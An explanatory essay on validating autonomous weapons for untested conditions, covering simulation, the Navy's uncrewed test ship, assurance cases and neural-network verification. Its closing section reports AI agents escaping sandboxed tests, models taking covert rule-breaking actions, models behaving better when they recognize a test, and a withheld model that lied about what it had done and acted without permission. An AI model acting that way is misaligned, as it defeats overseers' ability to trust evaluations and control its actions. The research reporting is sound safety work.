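The Pentagon's rules on extrapolating with simulations used to be blunter. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016), a memo from the director that the 2024 manual replaced, called it "extremely dangerous" to extrapolate into conditions where the physics, timelines or threats differ significantly. It also criticized teams that accredited a simulation after looking at a plot and finding it "close enough". Under the 2024 manual, testers must discuss extrapolated results in light of their limitations, and a lack of live data "may prevent" accreditation.

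The manual offers some ways around the problem. A team can break the simulation into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. It can vary the inputs to see which ones matter, compare the simulation with a more detailed one, or ask experts. It can also extrapolate using a physical law, provided it quantifies the uncertainty.

Simulation can extend test results when the physics is well understood. A team that has dropped inert bombs from 500 and 1,000 metres can predict a drop from 1,500 with some confidence, because gravity and drag follow the same laws at each height. There is no such law for what a frightened driver does when a drone appears overhead. The team could validate separate models of the camera, the recognizer and traffic, and still miss that frightened drivers pull under trees, where the recognizer performs poorly.

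However, live tests can often supply some of the data. After a trial over a real street with firing disabled, the simulation has to cover only what follows the command to fire, which is much less than simulating the whole street.

Simulations can go unaccredited for years. In its report for fiscal 2016, DOT&E wrote that it had told Congress and the Pentagon every year since 2010 that the simulations of America's missile defenses lacked accreditation, which limited its use of their results for quantitative evaluation.

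### The Navy's remotely controlled ship

The US Navy gets some of its missing live data from a remotely controlled ship, without risking a crew. It stopped testing close-in defenses on crewed ships after a target drone killed an instructor aboard USS Antrim in 1983. That year it put the former destroyer Stoddard into service as a **Self-Defense Test Ship**, and another former destroyer, Paul F. Foster, has filled that role since 2006. The ship carries the radars, guns and missiles under test, and no one is aboard when the targets come in.

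Tests with the uncrewed ship can be much more realistic than tests with a crewed one. According to *Arleigh Burke Destroyers*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, a supersonic target had to be aimed to one side of a crewed ship, coming no closer than 2.75 nautical miles (about 5 kilometres), and could not maneuver like some real missiles. With the uncrewed ship, the target could be aimed less than 400 feet to one side and could maneuver realistically.

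Defending a ship is hardest in those last few miles. Several missiles may arrive one behind another, debris from the first clutters the radar, and the ship must identify within seconds which targets are still coming. Some of its weapons, such as Phalanx, are autonomous.

The Navy wants to know the probability that a ship will destroy every missile in a raid, but live shots are expensive. By the rule of three, showing that a ship beats at least 95 percent of raids would take about 60 live raids without a failure. According to DOT&E, the Navy therefore fires at a few targets, uses the results to validate a simulation, and runs the simulation many times to estimate the probability. It has used this method for several classes of ship, including aircraft carriers.

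The live shots mattered. DOT&E (2015) reported that simulations, though useful, had "not been able to reproduce the results of many of these tests". Live shots also mattered for the Zumwalt class of destroyers. DOT&E's *Ship Self Defense for DDG 1000* reports that the Navy discovered severe problems during the class's events on the test ship. Inside Defense reported that three missile events in fiscal 2021 exposed performance limitations and supplied data for validating the simulation.

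By fiscal 2020 the Navy had run five of the ten test events it had planned for the Zumwalt and canceled the other five. DOT&E attributes the cancellations to schedule delays, earlier test performance and "unacceptably low performance predictions". Canceling tests in which a model predicts failure is a reasonable way to save missiles, but a team that does so never finds out whether those predictions were right, and its live data come mostly from conditions that suit the ship.

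### The dispute over the newest destroyers

The test office (DOT&E) and the Navy disagreed over testing a newer ship, the Flight III version of the Arleigh Burke destroyer. It has a new radar and a new version of Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's sensors and weapons. The existing test ship had neither. In August 2013 DOT&E rejected the Navy's Aegis test plan, partly because the plan lacked a credible simulation effort.

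Both sides wanted a simulation. They disagreed about which live data it needed. GAO set out their positions.

| Question | The Navy | DOT&E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is Aegis the same at close range? | Yes, so tests farther out are enough, and close engagements are less demanding | No, Aegis fights differently there, under severe time pressure |
| Can missile tests on the old test ship fill the gap? | Yes, combined with tests of Aegis at longer range | No, because a ship without Aegis uses the missiles differently |
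| Is a new test ship worth about $350 million? | No, the extra knowledge would be small | Yes, it is 1 to 2 percent of a program worth $50 billion or more |

DOT&E seems to have had the better argument. The Navy wanted to extrapolate from long range to short range, which is reasonable only if the system does the same thing at both. Aegis directs its weapons differently up close, so the assumption itself needed testing. DOT&E's *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer/Air and Missile Defense Radar (AMDR)/Aegis Combat System* adds that safety rules prevented crewed ships from testing five of the seven self-defense scenarios in the Navy's requirements.

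The Navy's position had some merit, since only a simulation could produce the probability it needed, and $350 million would buy a lot of other testing. But a Pentagon study in 2015 found that equipping the old test ship was the lowest-risk option, and DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about half the cost by later installing the equipment in a new destroyer.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Navy to fully fund the test ship in November 2016. The Navy budgeted the money, then removed it. He repeated the order in May 2017, but the Navy still hadn't complied when DOT&E published its report for that fiscal year.

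DOT&E approved a combined test plan for the Flight III destroyer, its radar and its version of Aegis in September 2022. DOT&E's recent *Aegis Modernization Program* doesn't mention a test ship with Aegis. The Navy received the first Flight III destroyer in June 2023. DOT&E had reported plans to use simulation for the self-defense assessment in fiscal 2023 and 2024, but the Navy now expects to accredit the simulation in fiscal 2028. There are not yet enough data to determine whether this version of Aegis is effective. Even the live targets do not fully imitate the most demanding missiles, according to DOT&E's *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer*.

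Meanwhile, the test ship is deteriorating. In January 2026, GAO reported that the ship had not been in dry dock since 2012 and that workers cleaning a tank with low-pressure water had blown a hole in it. The Navy has not decided whether to replace the ship. Its acquisition officials said they had no requirement for such a ship after fiscal 2029, while test officials said that validating simulations still requires realistic live-fire data.

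A drone team can copy part of this solution. The Navy kept the dangerous condition, a missile flying almost straight at a ship, and removed the people. That works when people matter to the test only as potential victims. A team can bomb an uncrewed truck in place of a crewed one, but it can't learn how civilians behave from a street with no people on it.

### Finding rare failures

Once a team has a simulation it trusts, it may still need an enormous number of runs. Suppose the drone attacks the wrong vehicle in a fraction $p$ of simulated missions, and the team estimates $p$ by running $n$ missions and counting. The standard error of the estimate, as a share of $p$, is

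$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

To get this down to 10 percent, $np$ has to be 100, so the team should expect about 100 failures. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, that takes 10 million runs. If each run takes a minute, a thousand computers would need about a week, and programmers might update the software before the runs finished.

**Importance sampling** makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the drone fails only when smoke and a livestock truck appear together, and then only one time in ten. If each appears in 1 percent of missions, independently, the failure rate is

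$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. The team now puts smoke in half of its runs and a truck in half. The drone fails in one run in 40. Each failure counts for only $(0.01/0.5)^2 = 0.0004$ of a failure, because the team made each condition 50 times as common as it should be. The estimate is still correct on average, but about 3,900 runs now give the same precision as 10 million did before.

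In real problems, the team rarely knows in advance which conditions to make more common. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car, using data on ordinary driving to correct the results. They reported that this made the evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They also ran a real car on a test track while it reacted to simulated traffic, so the method can work in tests that combine real vehicles with simulation.

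**Adaptive stress testing** looks for the most likely way a system could fail instead of estimating how often it fails. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as gusts of wind, sensor noise and the other side's moves. It earns points for causing a failure and loses points for unlikely disturbances. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid collisions. The algorithm searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers could then study plausible sequences of events that led to them.

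For a weapon, the same algorithm might control the enemy's truck, the jamming and the clouds in the simulation, and search for the most likely scenario in which the drone would cross its boundary.

All of these methods search only the conditions included in the simulation. If it has no livestock trucks, importance sampling can't make them more common, and the estimated failure rate will omit any failures they cause, however precise it is. The estimate also depends on the frequency assigned to each condition. If smoke is simulated in 1 percent of missions but appears in 10 percent of real ones, failures caused by smoke will be ten times as common as estimated, and more runs won't correct the error.

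### AI pilots outside the simulator

A learned controller is a neural network trained by trial and error to fly or drive. Most of this training happens in simulation because the network crashes constantly at first. The network may therefore learn to depend on details that the simulation gets wrong, in which case a good score in the same simulation is weaker evidence than usual of real-world performance.

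In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), Robin Ferede and colleagues at Delft University of Technology trained controllers for small racing drones in simulation and then flew them on real drones. Controllers trained on a single fixed model of the drone failed on the real one. When the researchers randomly varied the simulated drone's properties during training, the controllers became more robust but slower. Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by giving up some performance, but only for the properties they think to vary.

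AI software for fighter aircraft has also moved from simulation to real flight, with pilots aboard to take over. In December 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying AI software on the X-62A, a modified F-16. At first the aircraft fought simulated opponents, and DARPA reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems. By September 2023 the X-62A was flying practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Some of those changes were probably improvements rather than repairs, but with so many, simulation probably had not settled everything beforehand.

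In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. Centaur maneuvered the aircraft in practice combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen. The announcements of these flights come from organizations with a stake in the results, and three flights are too few to show much about failure rates.

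Still, the flights are decent evidence that maneuvering skill can transfer from simulation to a real aircraft. Maneuvering is probably one of the easier skills to transfer, because engineers know the aerodynamics of an F-16 very well. A practice dogfight also has only one opponent and no civilians. A drone's ability to find a launcher among farm vehicles depends on heat, dirt, shadows and people's habits, and nobody can model those nearly as well.

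### What a simulation can support

Simulation is best at finding faults. If a simulated drone chases a truck across a border because its timer stopped, programmers can check the code to see whether the real drone would do the same. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate for this, since a false alarm wastes only an afternoon of their time.

Simulation is also fairly good at ranking risks. If version A of the recognizer makes four times as many mistakes as version B on the same simulated streets, B is probably better on real ones, even if both error rates are wrong, because many of the simulation's flaws affect both versions alike. This reasoning fails if programmers tuned B on those streets, so a team should reserve some simulated streets for testing only.

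**Interpolation** needs a more accurate simulation, because the team now wants a number. Suppose the team has flown the drone with firing disabled over roads with 10 and with 50 vehicles per kilometre, and the simulation matched both results. Using the simulation for 30 vehicles per kilometre is reasonable, unless something new happens between those densities, such as traffic jams that hide one vehicle behind another.

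**Extrapolation** is the weakest use of simulation, but it is the one the missing tests call for. It is most defensible for predicting how a bomb falls and least defensible for predicting a rival government's reaction to a mistaken attack, where a simulation has the same limits as a crisis wargame. If a drone fails in a simulation of untested conditions, the result is still useful because it gives a commander a reason to keep the drone out of those conditions until someone has explained the failure. A simulated success shouldn't be enough to send the drone in.

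## How can safety be argued for conditions never tested?

Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition into a valley beside a border town, where the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. Nobody has tested the munition there, and success in simulation is not enough. The team can still write down why it expects the munition to operate safely, then have others check the reasoning for flaws. Engineers call this document an **assurance case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If safety is its only subject, they call it a safety case.

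### The parts of an assurance case

A case starts with a claim, such as "this munition will not attack outside its assigned area". The team splits it into claims small enough to support with evidence, such as a flight log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are whatever the argument takes as given. The team should also list the doubts that would defeat the argument if true. The Department of Defense calls these "defeaters" in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems and recommends writing an answer to each.

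*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of doubt. A rebutting doubt is evidence that the claim is false, such as a munition that hit a barn outside its area. An undercutting doubt is a reason to question whether the evidence supports the claim. Untested conditions mostly raise undercutting doubts. For example, if all forty test flights used the same square area, they provide little evidence about how the munition would perform in a long, narrow one, although it might perform well there.

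Safety cases grew out of disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The nuclear and oil industries had to argue from indirect evidence long before autonomous weapons were a concern, because some tests, such as setting fire to a crewed platform to see whether the crew can escape, are too dangerous to run. Hawkins writes that such arguments can make a claim more probable but can't prove it.

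### British and American policy

British defence projects already use safety cases to apply for many of the approvals they need from the Ministry of Defence's safety authorities. The ministry's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires teams to analyze the risks specific to their AI and include them in the wider safety case. Where appropriate, teams must also comply with Defence Standards 00-056 on system safety and 00-055 on software safety.

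Some of the policy's rules address untested conditions. A team must show that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its operating envelope. If the team tested the AI in a different system from the one the forces will use, it must analyze, understand and mitigate the differences, much as spaceflight engineers do with their lists of exceptions. If too much uncertainty remains, the team must not use AI. However, the Ministry of Defence calls the policy an "aiming point", and teams that can't yet comply may plan a route to compliance instead.

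Learned components make a safety case harder to write. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, but a neural network has no line of code for "do not select a bus". The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warned that AI may bring risks that are difficult to quantify in a safety case. It said it could not yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", meaning roughly that the rest of the design has to keep the AI's mistakes from causing harm.

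The best-known method for learned components comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the team fills in a template argument. In one example, engineers start with the requirement that a car detect pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away. They then turn it into requirements they can test the model against, such as that the box it draws around each pedestrian be at most 10 percent too large.

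The method takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied it to an emergency brake for cars, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for the learned component. The method also assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct, which the wider safety case has to show. There could therefore be excellent evidence that a recognizer meets a requirement to misidentify at most one vehicle in 1,000, when the commander needed at most one in 100,000.

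The US Department of Defense recommends both assurance cases and the York method but does not require either. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes basing the assurance of US military AI on explicit claims, which teams would maintain after fielding. It presents this as a way to field AI faster and more rigorously. These aims can conflict, because a team in a hurry has a reason to write a case that ends in approval.

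### A worked fragment

To argue that the fictional 12-kilogram munition from the list of exceptions will not attack outside its assigned area, the team must first define its terms. "Attack" here means diving at something and hitting it, so a crash after an engine failure needs a separate claim. The "assigned area" is the one the commander currently intends, which may differ from the one stored in the munition.

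Next, the team works out how close to the boundary the munition may attack. Suppose satellite navigation is accurate to 10 metres. If the signals stop, the munition relies on a motion sensor with a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, which puts its position wrong by another 50 metres after 100 seconds. The target's position relative to the munition may be wrong by 30 metres. A dive lasts up to ten seconds, during which a truck at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres. In the worst case these add up to

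$$10 + 50 + 30 + 200 = 290 \text{ metres}$$

so the munition must refuse any target within 300 metres of the boundary. It must also start no dive more than 90 seconds after losing the satellites, because the dive itself may take the last ten. In an area 5 kilometres square, the margin rules out nearly a quarter of the ground.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
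| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The munition holds the area the commander intends | 200 trial missions in which users loaded the right area | Users check the area as carefully in combat | The commander changes the area while the munition is out of radio contact |
| Its own position is wrong by at most 60 metres | Flights over surveyed markers, with and without satellite signals | It notices when it loses the satellites | An enemy transmits false signals that look genuine |
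| The target's relative position is wrong by at most 30 metres | Practice dives at surrogate trucks | Its map of ground height is accurate | It attacks in mountains that nobody has mapped well |
| It never starts a dive at a target it places within 300 metres of the boundary | A proof about the boundary code, and forty test chases | The fielded code is the code in the proof | Programmers change the code in an update |
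| The target moves at most 200 metres during a dive | Timed dives and the speeds of military trucks | The target is a truck | A pickup at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres |

The pickup alone would invalidate the argument, because it raises the worst case to 390 metres. The team must then either widen the margin or make the munition ignore fast vehicles. A team that had only reported forty clean chases after a slow truck might not have noticed this problem.

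The weakest evidence limits confidence in the whole safety case. If users load the correct area in all 200 trials, the rule of three still puts the upper bound on their error rate at 1.5 percent of missions, at 95 percent confidence, and proofs about the code do not lower that bound. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence in a case is difficult to judge, especially when some of the support is expert opinion.

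This claim is also fairly easy to support because it doesn't involve the target recognizer. For the same reason, a munition could hit a school bus inside its area without violating the claim.

### Finding doubts with a control structure

A list of doubts can include only those someone has thought of. **System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, gives analysts an orderly way to look for more. The Department of Defense recommends it as one method for planning tests.

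The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as dead civilians, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In this case the commander assigns an area, the operator loads it and can abort an attack, the munition's software chooses when to dive, and the autopilot moves the fins. For every command, the analysts ask what would happen if

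- nobody gave it when it was needed
- someone gave it when it was dangerous
- it came too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stopped too soon or went on too long.

Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could come about.

A "change the area" command can arrive too late even when the radio, the software and the operator all do what the system's designers expected. Suppose friendly troops advance into a valley, and the commander removes the valley from the area where a munition may attack. The munition is behind a ridge and out of contact, so it doesn't receive the order in time. It is still using the old area, and it attacks the troops. A live test would probably miss this, because the test team sets one area in the morning and has no reason to change it during the flight.

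Patriot's downing of the F/A-18 in 2003 followed a similar pattern, if Hawley's account is right. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired. Analysts would have had a decent chance of finding that combination without a live test if they had asked when a "ready" order would be dangerous.

STPA doesn't show how often any of this would happen. Analysts can also leave a controller out of the drawing, and it is easy to forget the enemy, who can feed the munition false information. The method works best early, when the team can still change the design. For the valley, the team might program the munition to stop attacking after two minutes without contact, then test that rule.

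### Four ways to reach an untested condition

Once the team knows what it is unsure about, it can **exclude a condition** from the operating envelope. It might state that nobody should use the munition where the enemy transmits false navigation signals. The safety argument then depends on forces knowing when they have left the envelope and being willing to stop. In war, the enemy can switch on a transmitter after launch, and a commander whose troops are under fire may use the munition anyway. The Ministry of Defence also requires teams to monitor the environment and to account for the AI's behavior wherever it could reasonably be expected to stray outside the envelope, including because of enemy action.

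The team can instead **bound the behavior with a verified monitor** that stops the warhead from arming outside the area. The monitor works whatever caused the main software to go wrong, including causes that nobody listed. But it needs the munition's position, and if it gets that from the same satellites as the main software, one false signal can give both the wrong position. Soldiers may also loosen the monitor's limits if it keeps interrupting valid attacks.

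A **mathematical proof** covers every possible input, including those that no test range could produce. It can show that the boundary code never permits a dive at a target that the munition calculates to be within 300 metres of the boundary. But the proof is about a model of the munition, so it holds only as far as the real munition matches that model. The two could differ if shrapnel damaged a sensor so that its errors exceeded the assumed limit, or if programmers sent out an urgent update without redoing the proof.

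The last option is to **infer from tested conditions** that are similar in a stated way. Suppose the munition has always respected its boundary over flat desert. The team argues that it will do the same in the valley, because the boundary code doesn't use the camera, so scenery can't affect it. Stating the reason lets a critic check it. She might reply that the munition will fly below the ridges, which hide some of the satellites, so the valley does differ in a way that matters. An enemy can also create differences, for instance by putting jammers only in the valley.

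Combining these arguments helps less when they share an assumption. An undetected false signal could defeat all four. The soldiers wouldn't know they had left the envelope, and the monitor, the proof and the comparison with desert all rely on the munition's estimate of its position. A camera that compares the ground with a stored map would probably strengthen the case more than a fifth argument based on satellites.

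The team has fewer options for misidentification. A monitor would have to tell buses from tanks, and it is hard to know which similarities between two streets affect a neural network's output. The best available argument is therefore often that the weapon won't be used where there is civilian traffic. For escalation, the team can limit how its own weapon responds but can't make any claim about the rival.

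### What a proof can cover in a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its outputs stay within a limit for every input in some set. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its networks recommend a turn based on five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a tool called Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early versions. One property is that a network won't report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and heading straight for the aircraft it guides.

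The computation needed for that kind of proof grows exponentially with the size of the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* also cites a comparison of verification tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, in which no tool could both handle large networks and always reach an answer.

Researchers have held an annual competition since 2020 to improve such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. ACAS Xu has about 13,000, and the largest network classifies photographs. The organizers set tasks on networks of these sizes, but the sizes don't show that the tools completed the proofs.

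The tools also try to prove only modest claims about a picture. In one task, the tool must show that the network gives the same answer for a small picture if every color value changes by up to 1/255 of its range, which a person would hardly notice. The networks for that task have fewer than 80,000 parameters and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. A proof about one picture of a tractor would cover slightly altered copies of that picture, but not a picture of the same tractor from behind or of a different tractor.

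Another task gets around this by replacing the camera with a generator network, which produces pictures of a taxiway from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. A second network steers the aircraft using those pictures. Although the two networks together have about 203,000 parameters, they have only four inputs, which makes a proof much more practical. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these include what a real camera would see.

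Verification tools can be wrong. Under the 2025 competition rules, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. One participating tool has a mode that handles large networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still describes the verification of neural networks as "an open problem".

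For the munition, a proof about a small steering network with a few inputs seems realistic. But nobody can yet prove that a recognizer will never select a bus, partly because nobody can define "bus" in terms of pixels.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all fourteen people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression and couldn't be reached by the crew.

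BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, after nearly four years of work that cost more than £400,000. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). The people writing the case had in effect treated those years as a long run of clean tests, although the fleet was ageing and had a history of fuel leaks.

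Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with when officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the case. He criticizes military safety cases in general for arguing that equipment is safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, which turns them into self-fulfilling prophecies.

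Leveson makes similar criticisms. As Hawkins summarizes them, safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who start from the claim that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Teams also often write the case after finishing the design, when acting on a serious doubt would be expensive, and they may treat the document as the goal. Safety cases for autonomous weapons seem especially prone to these problems, since a case for untested conditions contains more argument and less evidence that could prove its writers wrong.

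The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, argues that no evidence shows military AI systems follow even basic principles of safety engineering. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to select targets in Gaza. It says no one has published evaluations of them, and it wants a moratorium on military AI until developers supply adequate evidence.

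Secret evidence may exist, so the AI Now Institute has not shown that these systems would fail a proper assessment. Lavender and Gospel also recommend targets to people, so they are not autonomous weapons as such. But safety engineers normally put the burden of proof on the developer, so the lack of public evidence is a reasonable complaint. The institute wants assessments built around specific claims about specific uses. A good assurance case provides these, and the institute doesn't reject assurance cases.

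### Making the case harder to pass

Despite Nimrod, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them short, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The authority began work in 2010 as an independent regulator.

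Having independent reviewers is not enough by itself. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, according to an extract from the review published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon would need to have no stake in the sale, access to the software and the raw test logs, enough skill to understand both, and the power to delay fielding.

Two competent reviewers may still disagree about whether to accept an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that finding objective acceptance criteria is a problem, because different auditors should ideally reach the same result. The paper *Safety Cases* leaves open how far, and under what circumstances, safety cases do what people need them to. Support for them comes mostly from experience and common sense.

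Hawkins proposes that teams look for doubts after each step of the argument instead of at the end. In the worked fragment, the team would have had to consider the fast pickup before settling on a margin of 300 metres. This should reduce confirmation bias, at least if someone other than the writer can raise the doubts. A team can still fill its list with doubts it already knows how to answer, so reviewers should check whether any doubt led to a change in the weapon or its permitted uses.

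Narrowing the claim is probably the most useful remedy for untested conditions. York engineers John McDermid and Tim Kelly advised arguing in a safety case that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", because armed forces normally release systems into service with limits on their use. The munition's team could claim only that the weapon will not attack outside the area stored at launch if its targets are trucks moving no faster than 20 metres a second, its ground map is accurate and no one is transmitting false navigation signals.

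That claim would still apply in the valley if the enemy were only jamming. But the munition would be of little use there, because it would start no attacks after 90 seconds without satellite signals. The commander could learn this from the case before launching the munition, and the team would need better navigation equipment to make it more useful there.

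## What does the staged testing of frontier AI show about the same problem?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, also have to decide whether to release systems they have seen only in tests. Models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude can now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by writing code and operating other programs with little supervision. A developer can't let an agent attack a real hospital to find out whether it could break into the hospital's computers, just as a test team can't fly an armed drone over a market. In 2026, though, some agents got out of tests that their developers believed were contained, so there is now evidence of what happens when an agent can reach a real target.

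### From the sandbox to release

Developers first test a model in a **sandbox**, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's code can affect. Testers put simulated tools and targets inside it, such as an email account with invented correspondents or a copy of a program for the model to attack. Outside evaluators may examine the model too. If the results are good enough, the developer lets a limited group, often its own employees, use the model for real work before releasing it more widely. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public.

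| Stage | Nearest weapons counterpart | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Cleared range with a geofence | A drone has to cross the ground between it and a bystander, while an agent with a network connection can reach another continent at once |
| Simulated tools and targets | Surrogate targets | A copied program can be identical to the real one, but a scrapped hull isn't much like a crewed tank |
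| Outside evaluators | The Pentagon's test office | The developer usually decides what evaluators may see, whereas the office approves the test plans of major programs |
| Limited release | Trials by one unit with firing disabled | The model's actions have real effects |
| Wider release | Fielding | A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers |

A weapons range adds safety devices that the fielded weapon won't carry. But OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran its cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than its released models have, to find out what the models could do. This avoids much of the problem of monitors hiding faults, but it makes any leak from the sandbox far more dangerous.

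OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly allows for this. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for a "Critical" one. The rule for Critical models treats the test itself as a hazard, as range safety officers have always done.

Limited release can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees who tried a model built for long tasks saw it fail in ways that no pre-release test had captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The original tests had missed these failures because nobody had thought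 to include them. Such ordinary oversights are probably at least as common as gaps caused by safety limits.

### Models that recognize a test

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it from the user. In more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

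However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness made covert actions less common. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a model can appear safer partly because it recognizes the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of real tasks, recognizes a share $r$ of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Testers will then see it misbehave in a share

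$$(1-r)\,p$$

of their runs. If $p$ is 10 percent and $r$ is 80 percent, they will see 2 percent. A million more runs would measure that 2 percent very precisely without bringing it any closer to 10. Testers who knew $r$ could correct for it, but they would also have to know that recognition has exactly this effect.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real users. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These scores may partly reflect writing style. When several models judged one another's real sessions, about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings depended on which model had produced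 the session, so the researchers corrected for this in the main results.

These models were asked whether they were being tested. A model in the middle of a task may never consider the question, or it may recognize a test and not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones. Yet for every model, more than 93.9 percent of responses scored zero for any mention of a test.

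This limits what developers can learn from counting how often a model says it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam said this in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests designed to talk Beam out of its rules. That is mildly reassuring about how realistic the tests were, but the comparison covers only what Beam said.

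In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), even models that had been told they were in real use gave a probability of 15 to 55 percent that they were in a test. The paper also offers a less sinister explanation for some bad behavior in tests: models act out what researchers seem to expect.

There is decent evidence that the effect is small in many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests in the two settings. It also cites a finding that models which say they are in a test behave much as they would otherwise. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what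 people intend) because the model appeared to recognize the test. The evaluator declined without proof that the good behavior was an act, because nobody could rule that out.

A bad test result is much easier to use than a good one. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. If recognizing a test mainly makes models behave better, the tests are unlikely to have overstated the problem. Li and colleagues point out, however, that a model may also behave badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

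### Is a drone on a range doing the same thing?

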